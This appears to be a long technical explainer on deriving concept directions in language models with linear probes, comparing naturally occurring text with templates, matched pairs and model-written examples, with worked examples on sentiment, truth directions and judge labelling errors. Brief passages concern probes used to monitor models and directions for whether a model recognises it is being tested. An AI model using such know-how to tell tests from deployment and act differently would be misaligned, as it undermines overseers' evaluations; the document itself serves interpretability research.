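# Finding concept directions in language models with probes: naturally occurring text versus constructed datasets

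## Concept directions, probes and two ways of getting their data

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations without changing the model. They use it to test whether the activations carry information about a concept, such as whether a review is favourable, a statement is true or a request is dangerous. Most probes are linear, and fitting a linear probe yields a direction in the space of the model's activations. Texts that show the concept tend to lie further along that direction than texts that don't. Researchers use these directions to monitor models, and sometimes add them to a model's activations to change what it writes.

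Fitting a probe requires labelled examples. Researchers can label text that people or deployed systems produced for other purposes, or they can create text for the probe. This choice affects the direction the probe finds, sometimes heavily. Researchers disagree about which kind of text yields a direction closer to the model's own representation of a concept, if it has one.

### From activations to directions

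A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which revises a token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. So after several layers, the vector for "bank" in a sentence about a river differs from the one in a sentence about a loan. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer, or an average of such vectors over several tokens. It has 768 numbers in the standard version of BERT, a language model from 2018, and several thousand in many current models.

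The idea that concepts correspond to directions among such vectors goes back to older systems that gave each word a single fixed vector. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the best-known finding, that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". If the same arithmetic works for many pairs, then the direction from "man" to "woman" is the same whatever the starting word.

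The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to whole language models. In its popular form, it holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that this could mean all features or only some. The claim about all features is false, since some language models arrange the days of the week, for instance, in a circle, which needs two dimensions. If the claim covers only some features, it is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that it didn't cover the feature that failed.

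Their remedy is to state the hypothesis for one model, one place inside it, one feature and one distribution of texts. The texts matter because a regularity can hold on one test set and mostly fail on another. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. The exact feature matters too. Linear probes on a model trained on records of the board game Othello reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black pieces from white. Accuracy rose to 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead, so the model did contain the information, but under a description the researchers hadn't tried.

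A concept direction is a vector in activation space such that an activation's projection onto it tracks whether, or how strongly, a concept is present. The definition doesn't specify the texts on which this must hold, and most of the argument about data is about which texts those should be.

### How a linear probe scores a text

Call the activation x and the direction w. The probe multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

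score = w·x + b

If the score exceeds a threshold, usually zero, the probe labels the text positive, meaning the concept is present. For example, if an activation has only two numbers, x = (2, 1), and the probe has direction w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, the score is 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1, so the label is positive. The direction w is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, and the score increases as an activation moves away from the boundary on the positive side. There are several ways to find w. The simplest is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones.

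A word's score along the same direction can change from one layer of a model to another. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, fitted a direction for positive versus negative sentiment in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and tracked the scores of negated words, such as "fail" in "You never fail". These words scored as negative in the first layer, but by the tenth the negation had usually made their scores positive.

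Accuracy depends on the threshold, so researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three favourable reviews score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three unfavourable ones score 0.8, −0.5 and −1.2. There are nine ways to pair a favourable review with an unfavourable one, and the favourable review scores higher in all but one (0.3 against 0.8), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

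Adding 10 to all six scores leaves the AUROC at 0.89, but a probe with its threshold at zero would then classify every review as favourable. A probe can therefore rank new texts well but classify them badly until someone resets the threshold.

### Where the examples come from

Naturalistic data is text that people or deployed systems produced for reasons unrelated to the probe, and that somebody later labelled for the concept. Constructed data is text made for the probe. Some of it is made by filling slots in a fixed sentence or prompt, and some comes as matched pairs, two texts intended to differ only in the concept. Language models write a growing share of constructed data. For example, *From Stories to Features* (2026) derived directions for 1,036 concepts from pairs of synthetic stories, one for the concept and one for its opposite.

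Here is favourable sentiment in each form.

| Kind of data | Example | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Filled template | I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is | The words chosen for the two slots |
| Matched pair | This movie was great. / This movie was terrible. | The one word that changes |
| Model-written passage | Nobody in our row moved when the credits came up. My sister, who hates war films, asked when we could see it again. | The instruction to the model that wrote it |
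| Real review | "The Rock is destined to be the 21st Century's new 'Conan'" | People who read it afterwards |

The template and the pair come from Tigges and colleagues. Their template stops before the verdict, so the model has to supply it, and they fill its slots from 85 adjectives and 8 verbs. The third row is an illustration. The last row is the start of a sentence from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews with human labels.

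The template keeps nearly everything except sentiment fixed, including topic, word order and (roughly) length. This makes it attractive, but it also means that a probe fitted to it is never trained on irony, faint praise or plot summaries. The real review contains no plainly approving adjective, so a reader has to know that calling an action star the new Conan is praise. The approval also appears alongside an actor's name, a genre and a period.

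A nuisance feature is anything other than the concept that varies in the data and shows up in the activations. If the favourable reviews in a collection are mostly about action films, a probe for favourable sentiment can score well by detecting action films.

### Three claims that often run together

When a probe works, saying that the model "represents" the concept can imply three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

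The most modest is that a linear probe can read the concept from the activations. Lee and colleagues call this representation formation and write it, in essence, as

average over texts from D of loss(W·x + b, y) ≤ ε

Here y is the true label, the loss measures the probe's error, ε is the largest acceptable error, and D is the distribution of texts. *How much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) established a claim of this kind about predicting how many tokens remained in a model's answer. On natural-language datasets, a probe that read only the end of the prompt made errors 0.57 to 0.88 times as large as those of a constant guess. The probe was a single linear layer, which can do little computation of its own, so the information was probably already in the activations. But the claim is specific to D, so a good result on one distribution doesn't establish it for others.

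A stronger claim is that the same direction can be used to read the concept across many contexts. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) gives a strict version of this claim for image models. When only the concept's value changes in an input, the activation must always move along the same fixed vector, though the distance can vary. Classes can be perfectly separable without meeting this condition.

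Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that relying on one corpus can be badly misleading. They found the sentences in several corpora that scored highest on a single coordinate of BERT's final-layer vector. The top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia passages reported dated events, and the top sentences from a collection of novels described characters pulling documents and walkie-talkies out of bags and coats. Each pattern looked like a clear concept, and random directions produced the same effect. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concept directions, which hold throughout the space, from dataset-level ones, which have a meaning only in the region where one corpus lies.

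Some directions do carry over. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) fitted a direction to words shown in isolation and applied it, in an early layer of Llama 2 7B, to held-out words in Wikipedia sentences. The AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.94 on isolated words. But a failure to carry over doesn't refute the modest claim. In one experiment in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), removing the sentence numbering from otherwise identical text reduced the accuracy of fixed probes from 20.6–28.9% to 11.1–12.2%. The paper notes that some other readout may still recover the information.

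The remaining claim is that the model uses the direction in producing its output. Testing this requires an intervention, because even an accurate probe may be reading information that the model carries but does not use. Tigges and colleagues took pairs of favourable and unfavourable texts, swapped only the part of the activation that lay along a sentiment direction, and checked whether the model's classification reversed. All the directions came from template texts. The best one, which had been fitted specifically to change the output, reversed every classification on template texts and 53.5% on real reviews. A plain difference of means reversed 81.8% and 17.4%, and a random direction had almost no effect. So the model does use something along these directions, but how much it uses them also depends on the text.

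Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that reading and intervening require different mathematical objects. Suppose we double the first number in every activation. The first number in the difference between any two activations also doubles, but a probe has to halve its first weight to return the same score as before. A vector that is good for reading is therefore not guaranteed to be good for intervening, though the two are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length.

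### The dispute over data

The case for naturalistic data starts from how models acquire concepts. Millière traces modern language modelling to the distributional hypothesis, which proposes that words in similar contexts have related meanings, and to the linguist J. R. Firth, who wanted meaning studied in large samples of authentic use. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, hold that the concepts a model can learn are limited by how often words occur in its training data and which words they occur with. On this view, researchers should look for a model's concept of danger in the sort of text where danger naturally comes up. Neither source says this about probes, though, and it doesn't necessarily follow. A concept learned from natural text might still be tested well with constructed examples, just as opticians test colour vision with printed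 plates even though people learn colours from cluttered scenes.

Constructed text brings nuisance features of its own. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions for "this is a test" by wrapping identical tasks in different wordings. Directions from the same wording, fitted on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Directions from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37. More tasks would not have exposed the problem, since each wording gave a stable direction.

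Some concepts also don't fit the paired format. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, note that "is about an animal" has no natural opposite in the way that "male" has "female". In the output-length experiments of Merzouk and colleagues, probes fitted to natural-language tasks beat a constant guess on synthetic tasks in 10 of 18 cases, while probes fitted to synthetic tasks did so on natural-language tasks in 0 of 22. The synthetic tasks consisted of counting up or down to a number, so the comparison is very unfavorable to constructed data.

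Those who prefer controlled examples reply that naturally occurring text doesn't show which of its many regularities a probe has learned. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of a probe for French, whose direction could also encode maleness if French text were disproportionately about men. Comparing "roi" with "king" avoids this problem because both words refer to men.

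*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises the same objection to how studies commonly test whether models recognise evaluations, which is by contrasting benchmark questions with users' chats. The two differ in layout as well as in purpose. To separate the effects of layout and purpose, an experimenter needs examples of each purpose in each layout, and ordinary collections seldom contain all four combinations.

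Natural text also varies by source. The four corpora that Bolukbasi and colleagues used were all written by people for people, yet a linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) found a similar dependence on source in images, where concept vectors learned from two photograph collections generally did not agree well. Anyone who advocates using natural data therefore still has to specify which data, and a large corpus from one source may be as narrow in its own way as a template.

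Much of this disagreement depends on whether the model has one representation of a concept or several, which argument alone can't settle. If the model uses the same representation of sentiment for film reviews, complaints and letters home, clean pairs should find it with little effort, and natural text is mainly useful for checking the result. If it has several loosely related representations, each tied to its own kind of text, the pairs find one of them, while a direction fitted to a broad natural corpus averages over several, weighted by what the corpus contains. The answer could well differ between concepts and between layers of the same model.

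## Building a dataset from templates and matched pairs

A researcher who constructs a dataset decides what the positive and negative examples share and how they differ. This involves defining the concept, writing templates, filling their slots, evening out accidental differences and choosing which token's activation to read. Marks and Tegmark (2023) documented all of these choices in *The Geometry of Truth*, their search for a truth direction in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. Their statements about cities are a convenient example.

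### From a definition to a list of sentences

The definition of a concept determines which similar concepts it excludes. Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean the truth or falsehood of a factual statement. They exclude correct answers to questions, insincere opinions such as "I like that plan", and obedience, such as giving a wrong answer when a user asks for one. They also use only simple facts that the models have very probably learned. If a probe failed on obscure facts, it would be unclear whether the direction was wrong or the model had not learned the facts.

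In the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", only the two names vary, so a probe can't use the topic or the sentence structure to tell true statements from false ones.

The first slot holds cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, taken from a public list, excluding city-states and cities that share a name with another on the list. Each city appears once with the right country and once with a wrong one, so its name alone carries no information about the label.

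The country's name could still reveal whether a statement about a city's location is true. Suppose a fifth of the cities are Chinese and the list has 50 countries. If every wrong country were equally likely, "China" would end 20% of the true statements and under 2% of the false ones, and a probe could classify most of the statements ending in "China" correctly by detecting that word. Marks and Tegmark therefore drew each wrong country in proportion to its frequency among the true statements.

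Joining two statements with "and" creates a different imbalance. If each half is true half the time, independently of the other, the whole is true only a quarter of the time. They drew the halves independently but made each true with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, so that the whole would be true half the time.

Sometimes one set of negative examples can't match the positive examples in every irrelevant respect. *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs* (2024) studied category membership, such as a raven being an animal. A random wrong pair would differ from "raven – animal" in how similar the two words are and in how general the second word is, so the researchers built two negative sets. One keeps the second word equally general, as in "raven – person". The other pairs words from the same category, which are about as similar to each other as the words in the positive pairs.

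The choice of token matters because each token's activation also holds information about the token itself. To choose one, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended by asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true. They replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the same prompt about Toronto, and recorded how far the answer shifted from FALSE towards TRUE. Replacing activations had large effects in three places: at the city's name, at the last word and full stop of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. They chose to read the full stop. When they read the last word instead, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether they were true or false.

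### Counterfactual pairs

Park and colleagues give a formal version of this matching. They define a concept through counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen", whose members differ in that concept and nothing else. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) adapts their definition as follows. A concept has a linear representation if there is a single unit vector u such that, for every pair,

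vector with the concept − vector without it = α·u, where α > 0

The length α can vary from pair to pair, but the direction can't.

Suppose "king" is the vector (5, 1), "queen" is (5, 3), "man" is (2, 1) and "woman" is (2, 2). Subtracting "king" from "queen" gives (0, 2), and subtracting "man" from "woman" gives (0, 1), which points in the same direction. The first number cancels because both words in each pair share it. With longer texts, subtraction also removes topic, language and layout if both texts share them, and nobody has to identify these shared features first. If every example in a dataset has a partner, the difference between the two class averages equals the average of the differences within pairs, so a difference-of-means direction also cancels what the pairs share.

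The cancellation is exact only if the shared content contributes equally to both vectors. If a model represents a queen as more than royalty plus femaleness, the subtraction leaves a remainder. Averaging over many pairs shrinks remainders that point in different directions, but not one that recurs in every pair.

Park, Choe and Veitch tested the idea on pairs from a word-analogy dataset. The differences within true pairs were more parallel to the concept's direction than those within random pairs. The comparison with random pairs is important because, according to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, the right angles Park and colleagues report between concepts occur practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't.

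Suitable pairs are also hard to find. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) and *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) both say new ones are difficult to construct, and both reuse a set of 27 from Park and colleagues. The set includes changes of verb ending, such as "accept" to "accepts" and "add" to "adding". These are about the easiest case, because almost nothing else changes. But changing a sentence from safe to dangerous usually changes what it is about. Lee and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't extend naturally to a feature such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Like "is about an animal", that feature has no obvious opposite.

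Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that Park's framework needs pairs of single tokens and can't handle ambiguous ones. They instead use differences between activations, so each side of a pair can be a whole text, and they treat each difference as a noisy sample of the concept's true direction.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) combines constructed word pairs with natural contexts. The researchers assembled more than 300 pairs, such as verbs with their past tenses, and ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through a model. They then grouped the contexts by which side of the pairs the model's top next-token predictions fell on. This method doesn't require anyone to write sentences, but it only works for concepts that affect the choice of the next word.

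### Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether a model has one representation of truth that covers different topics and sentence structures. An earlier truth probe had failed on statements containing "not", which was a reason to doubt it. They therefore built several small datasets, each with a fixed topic and template, and tested how well probes trained on one dataset worked on the others.

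| Set | Example or template | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. (true) | Template |
| Negated cities | The city of [city] is not in [country]. | Template |
| Translations | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. (false) | Template, checked by hand |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. (true) | Template |
| Comparisons, with "larger" or "smaller" | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. (false) | Template |
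| Compound statements | It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2]. | Pairs of city statements, with "and" or "or" |
| Uncurated claims | Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable. (labelled true) | Three datasets from earlier studies |

The negated sets help to separate truth from probability. A language model learns to predict text, so a probe that seems to detect truth might instead be detecting statements to which the model assigns high probability. The probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 in the plain city statements and 0.95 in the translations. In the negated sets, the correlations were negative, at −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the statement false.

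Another dataset, `likely`, consists of 10,000 nonfactual passages written by LLaMA-13B, each ending in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. A direction fitted to it should capture how probable the text is rather than whether it is true.

When Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations, true and false statements separated clearly within each templated set, but the direction of separation sometimes differed between sets. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the plain and negated city statements separated in opposite directions. The two directions were at right angles in later layers, and aligned in layers after that. The "larger" and "smaller" comparisons separated in opposite directions in the 13B model but in the same direction in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers and smaller models represent something like close association between two words,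 which correlates with truth in statements like "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in statements like "Paris is not in France". They think later layers and larger models represent something more abstract.

To test transfer, they fitted probes to one set and applied them to the others. Adding the negated city statements to the plain ones improved average accuracy, mainly because the probes did better on negated translations. Adding "smaller than" number comparisons to "larger than" ones also helped, even though number comparisons look nothing like the other sets. In the two larger models, probes fitted only to number comparisons classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Shared words or topics can't easily explain this result, which is the paper's best evidence that the models have some general representation of truth. Probes fitted to `likely` did well on the plain translations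 but worse than chance on sets where truth and probability diverge.

The intervention experiments asked whether the model uses these directions. Marks and Tegmark showed the model two translations marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to judge, and shifted the activations at the end of the third along a probe's direction. On their scale, 0 means that the shift had no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuine true ones, or the reverse. These are the results for LLaMA-2-13B with difference-of-means directions:

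| Training data | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| "Larger" comparisons | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" comparisons | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| `likely` | 0.70 | 0.54 |

A direction learned from sentences about cities can reverse the model's answers about Spanish vocabulary. The fitting method also mattered. Logistic regression, which adjusts the weights to classify the training examples as well as possible, scored 0.33 and 0.52 on the two city sets combined, although its accuracy as a classifier was similar.

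Two rows don't fit a simple explanation. Adding the "smaller" comparisons made the probe a better classifier of translations but a weaker intervention, which Marks and Tegmark call surprising. The `likely` direction worked well even though it should contain nothing about truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability are closely correlated in the plain translations on which they tested every intervention. If they are right, the other rows could partly reflect probability too. The negated translations would have been a better test, because pushing towards "probable" and pushing towards "true" should have opposite effects on them.

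*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why a model trained to predict text would develop a truth direction. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model that distinguishes the two will predict the next statement better. In the paper, a one-layer model trained on data with this property first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false statements along a line. If large models learn truth this way, the direction might partly track whether a text is reliable, and a dataset of isolated sentences about cities would not reveal this.

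### Harder statements and added instructions

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) reused the plain, negated and "and" versions of the city statements and added harder tasks. Three involve counting, for example "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Three more use equations with one, two or three operations, and their false answers are off by at most 10. They fitted logistic probes at every layer of four models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, and concentrated on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

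A probe fitted to plain city statements ranked new ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on the negated statements was near 0, so it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers it began to rank both kinds correctly. Testing only on plain statements would not reveal the failure on negated ones, because the probe scores as well on plain statements at layer 5 as at layer 16.

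At layer 25, a probe fitted to one-step equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three original kinds of city statement, which supports Marks and Tegmark's view that the direction is general. But this generality doesn't extend to harder statements. A probe fitted to lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, whereas a probe fitted to lists of five scored 0.82. Most of the drop appeared as soon as the list had three cities. With only two, a model can check each one without really counting. A probe fitted to two-step equations scored under 0.65 on three-step ones. The harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues can't rule out that length contributes.

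They then added "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and fitted the probes again. For the three original kinds of city statement, the new directions were almost orthogonal to the old ones. For the counting and arithmetic tasks, the new and old directions were also far apart in the early and middle layers, but more similar in the last layers.

Applying the old probes to the new activations lowered the AUROC by amounts that varied widely by task and layer. On plain and negated city statements, it fell sharply, but only at certain layers. On the counting tasks, it fell by a large amount at every layer. It fell least on arithmetic, where the largest drop was at layer 12 on one-step equations. The probe reached only about 0.65 there even without the instruction. A probe therefore doesn't always fail when the directions are nearly orthogonal, because a 4,096-dimensional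 activation can contain several directions that separate the same two classes.

Instructions also improved transfer in some cases. The average AUROC for transfer from one-step equations to the original city statements rose from 0.96 to 1.0. For two-step equations, which had transferred weakly, it reached 0.96.

Much of the shift in truth directions that Poulis and colleagues attribute to instructions may come from probing a different token, with the question adding to it. Without "Answer:" in the prompt, the probe uses the activations at the full stop that ends the statement. With "Answer:", it uses those at a later token, where the model is about to reply. When they kept the question but removed "Answer:", the direction was again close to the one from bare statements. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with nonsense ("Green table running bright."), the direction moved well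 away from the bare-statement one in most layers, though less far than with a real question. An effect of token position would also fit Marks and Tegmark's finding that directions from bare statements still worked for interventions in a prompt that asked for a verdict, because those interventions changed the activations at the end of the statement.

### Having a model write the examples

Templates suit truth because the word that fills one slot can decide whether a statement is true, but there is no such slot for ambition or envy. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for concepts like these, called delineation, and applies it to ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

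They collected 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from old books on Project Gutenberg to serve as patterns. For each passage, GPT-4o wrote one example with the concept and one without, keeping the order of subjects and verbs but changing the meaning. One pattern was a line of dialogue from a Miss Anstice, and the resulting pair for ambition was:

- Present: "I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently.
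- Absent: "I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty.

Several further steps limited label leakage, meaning accidental clues that give the answer away. The prompts rotated through settings such as sport, politics and music, so that no single topic would mark the positive examples. A separately prompted classifier relabelled every example, and the researchers kept only pairs whose members received opposite labels. The classifier agreed with human labels 92–98% of the time, depending on the concept. The researchers also removed pairs containing giveaway word stems, such as "ambit" and "aspir" for ambition. The final datasets had between 8,296 and 15,350 examples.

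Abdelwahab and colleagues tested seven models from three families. The following figures cover one model from each family. They show the percentage of held-out examples that a linear probe classified correctly from the last token at layer 15.

| Model | Ambition | Investigation | Democracy | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 91 | 90 | 96 | 95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91 | 88 | 94 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 89 | 89 | 95 | 90 |

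Another of their results makes these numbers less impressive. They averaged Llama-3-8B's token vectors for each example before any layer had processed them, and a probe on this average detected ambition with 87% accuracy. The average reflects only which words occur, not their order, so the words alone are usually enough to predict the label despite the filtering. In the example above, "aim" is a fairly strong sign of ambition but contains neither of the forbidden stems.

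The prompts may have made this worse by specifying positive examples in which the concept was obvious and negative examples that were irrelevant to it and didn't show its opposite. A probe fitted to such data learns to separate talk of goals and striving from all other text, without having to distinguish an ambitious person from an unambitious one. Unlike Park's counterfactual pairs, the texts in each pair also differ in much more than the concept, so subtracting one from the other cancels little except sentence structure.

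As a check, Abdelwahab and colleagues randomised the training labels, and accuracy dropped to around 50%. The probe's accuracy therefore probably depends on the correct labels. However, this check can't detect leakage, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between a giveaway word and the concept label.

In a more informative experiment, Abdelwahab and colleagues had a model write 50 stories for each concept, with the concept present in only two of each story's 32 sentences. Averaged over the stories about ambition, the last-token probe's output rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell again afterwards, while a probe on the running average of all tokens did not show this pattern. So the last-token probe follows something local in a longer text. That could be vocabulary, since words about ambition probably appear in the same two sentences. Abdelwahab and colleagues also warn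 that their test accuracy may not carry over to data from other sources.

### Features that always accompany the concept

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Every true statement about a city is also one that educated people accept, and adding more cities wouldn't change that. Matched pairs don't help either. Changing "Canada" to "the United States" after "Chicago is in" makes the statement both true and widely believed, so subtracting one member of the pair from the other leaves both differences.

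Separating truth from common belief would require true statements that most people reject and false ones that most people accept. The model may well be wrong about those statements too, so if a probe failed on them, it would be unclear whether the probe had found the wrong direction or the model had not learned the facts. Marks and Tegmark chose simple facts to avoid this ambiguity.

Researchers could use the negated sets to detect the influence of probability because they had already thought of it as a rival explanation. Even when researchers have a good list of rival explanations, crossing them all with the concept soon becomes impractical. Ten nuisance features with two values each have 1,024 combinations, each of which needs positive and negative examples.

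Contexts that nobody thinks to include are harder to guard against, because nothing in the finished dataset shows that they are missing. Noël could detect the effect of wording only by writing "this is a test" in several ways. Even ordinary contexts can be left out. The three main studies that Poulis and colleagues build on all fitted their truth directions to statements without an instruction asking the model whether they were correct, so their tests couldn't have shown whether those directions would still work at the token where a model is about to answer.

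## Building a dataset from naturally occurring text

Naturally occurring text includes contexts that template authors would not think of. But it isn't organized around the concept, so researchers have to find relevant passages, label them, and then work out what else differs between the positive and negative examples. Each step can add errors or nuisance features.

### Choosing a corpus and finding passages

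The easiest corpora to use already have labels. Feldhus and Kopf point to collections of beer and hotel reviews in which people have labeled opinions on particular aspects. These labels are reliable enough for controlled experiments, but they limit researchers to concepts that somebody has already labeled.

Other labels come from existing records. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 classification datasets for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, including one on whether a headline ran on the front page and another on whether it appeared during the Obama administration. Such labels take little work to collect and are usually correct, but they may be only loosely related to the text. One feature inside the model identified the Obama-era headlines with an AUROC of 0.78, although it seemed to respond to strings of numbers and mathematical notation.

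If a concept has no existing labels, researchers have to search text for examples of it. A common source is WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found 14,727 prompts about security and privacy in WildChat's 3.2 million conversations, or about one for every 217 conversations. Searching by keyword is easy, but then every positive example contains a keyword, and the probe can detect the keywords instead of the concept. Taking the negative examples from the same search results helps, because they contain the keywords without the concept.

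Researchers usually also filter the corpus. The security study excluded conversations flagged as toxic, and its researchers read the 200 longest prompts and 500 random ones to choose a maximum length. The longest were mostly jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), coding requests and pasted text. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with WildChat's 478,498 English transcripts, removed those tagged as adversarial or explicit, and sampled 100,000 at random. These filters suit studies of ordinary use, but they would remove many of the positive examples needed for a probe for dangerous requests, along with the strange formats that make natural text attractive.

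### Labelling a rare concept

A language model can label passages far more cheaply than people can, but if the concept is rare, even an accurate model can produce a mostly wrong set of positives. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe such a judge with two numbers. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of true positives that it labels positive, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of true negatives that it labels negative. If a fraction θ of the passages are truly positive, the judge will on average label this fraction positive:

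p = q₁·θ + (1 − q₀)·(1 − θ)

Suppose that 500 of 100,000 passages describe a real danger, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

| | Truly dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels dangerous | 450 | 4,975 |
| Judge labels not dangerous | 50 | 94,525 |

The judge labels 95% of the passages correctly, but only 450 (8.3%) of the 5,425 passages it labels dangerous actually are. A probe trained on these labels would learn mainly from passages mislabeled as dangerous.

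Solving the equation for θ gives a corrected estimate of how common the concept is:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here that is (0.05425 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.005, which is correct. But the correction doesn't identify which of the 5,425 passages are wrong, so it can't repair the training data. Researchers also have to estimate the judge's error rates from a human-labelled sample, and when positives are rare, small errors in those rates can greatly change the result. Putting the specificity at 0.955 instead of 0.95 more than doubles the estimate of θ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting both error rates and justifying any decision to use one calibration for several models. Using one calibration for several corpora should also be justified, since a judge may make different mistakes on chats than on news articles.

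If a second judge with the same error rates rereads the 5,425 passages, and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, about 405 dangerous and 249 harmless passages remain, few enough for people to read. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because two language models may well both mistake a crime novel for a threat. The two judges also wrongly reject 95 of the 500 dangerous passages, probably the less obvious ones.

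Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, built test sets for harmful replies and for replies that follow the user's instruction. Two language models had to agree with the label implied by how each example was built, and people then verified 30–40% of the examples.

How much label errors matter depends on what the mislabelled passages have in common. Let m₊ and m₋ be the average activations of the true positives and true negatives. Suppose that true positives make up a fraction a of the passages labelled positive and a fraction b of those labelled negative. If the errors are unrelated to anything else in the text, then on average

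difference between the labelled classes = (a − b)·(m₊ − m₋)

If the judge's errors are random, the difference between the two averages points in the same direction as with perfect labels, but it is shorter and so harder to estimate from a limited sample. But if most of the judge's false positives are crime novels, the average of the labelled positives is close to the average for crime novels, and the direction detects fiction about crime. Adding more passages labelled by the same judge won't fix this.

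Human labels also contain errors. CoLA is a dataset of sentences that people marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that many sentences labeled grammatical, but scored as ungrammatical by their probes, did look ungrammatical. They then had three language models vote on 1,000 random sentences, and the majority disagreed with about 25% of the labels. In the dataset's original validation, native speakers had disagreed with 13%. The language models may have applied a stricter standard, so 25% is not necessarily the error rate.

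Rereading the examples where a probe's prediction differs from the label is a quick way to find labelling mistakes. Researchers should also recheck a random sample, because correcting only the labels that differ from the probe's predictions biases the dataset towards what the probe has already learned.

### Removing duplicates and matching the classes

Natural corpora contain a surprising amount of repetition. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found large spikes in the daily number of conversations in the later part of a WildChat release, as well as "templated" conversations. It removed 677,000 conversations by filtering out IP addresses that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages, or that had more than 161 conversations. For most of its analysis, it also excluded everything from September 2024 onwards.

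If near-copies of a passage appear in both the training and test data, the probe can score well by memorising them. A prompt that one person reuses many times can also dominate a class average. Removing near-duplicates mostly solves both problems. Keeping all of a user's conversations in either the training or the test data prevents the probe from scoring well by recognising that user's style.

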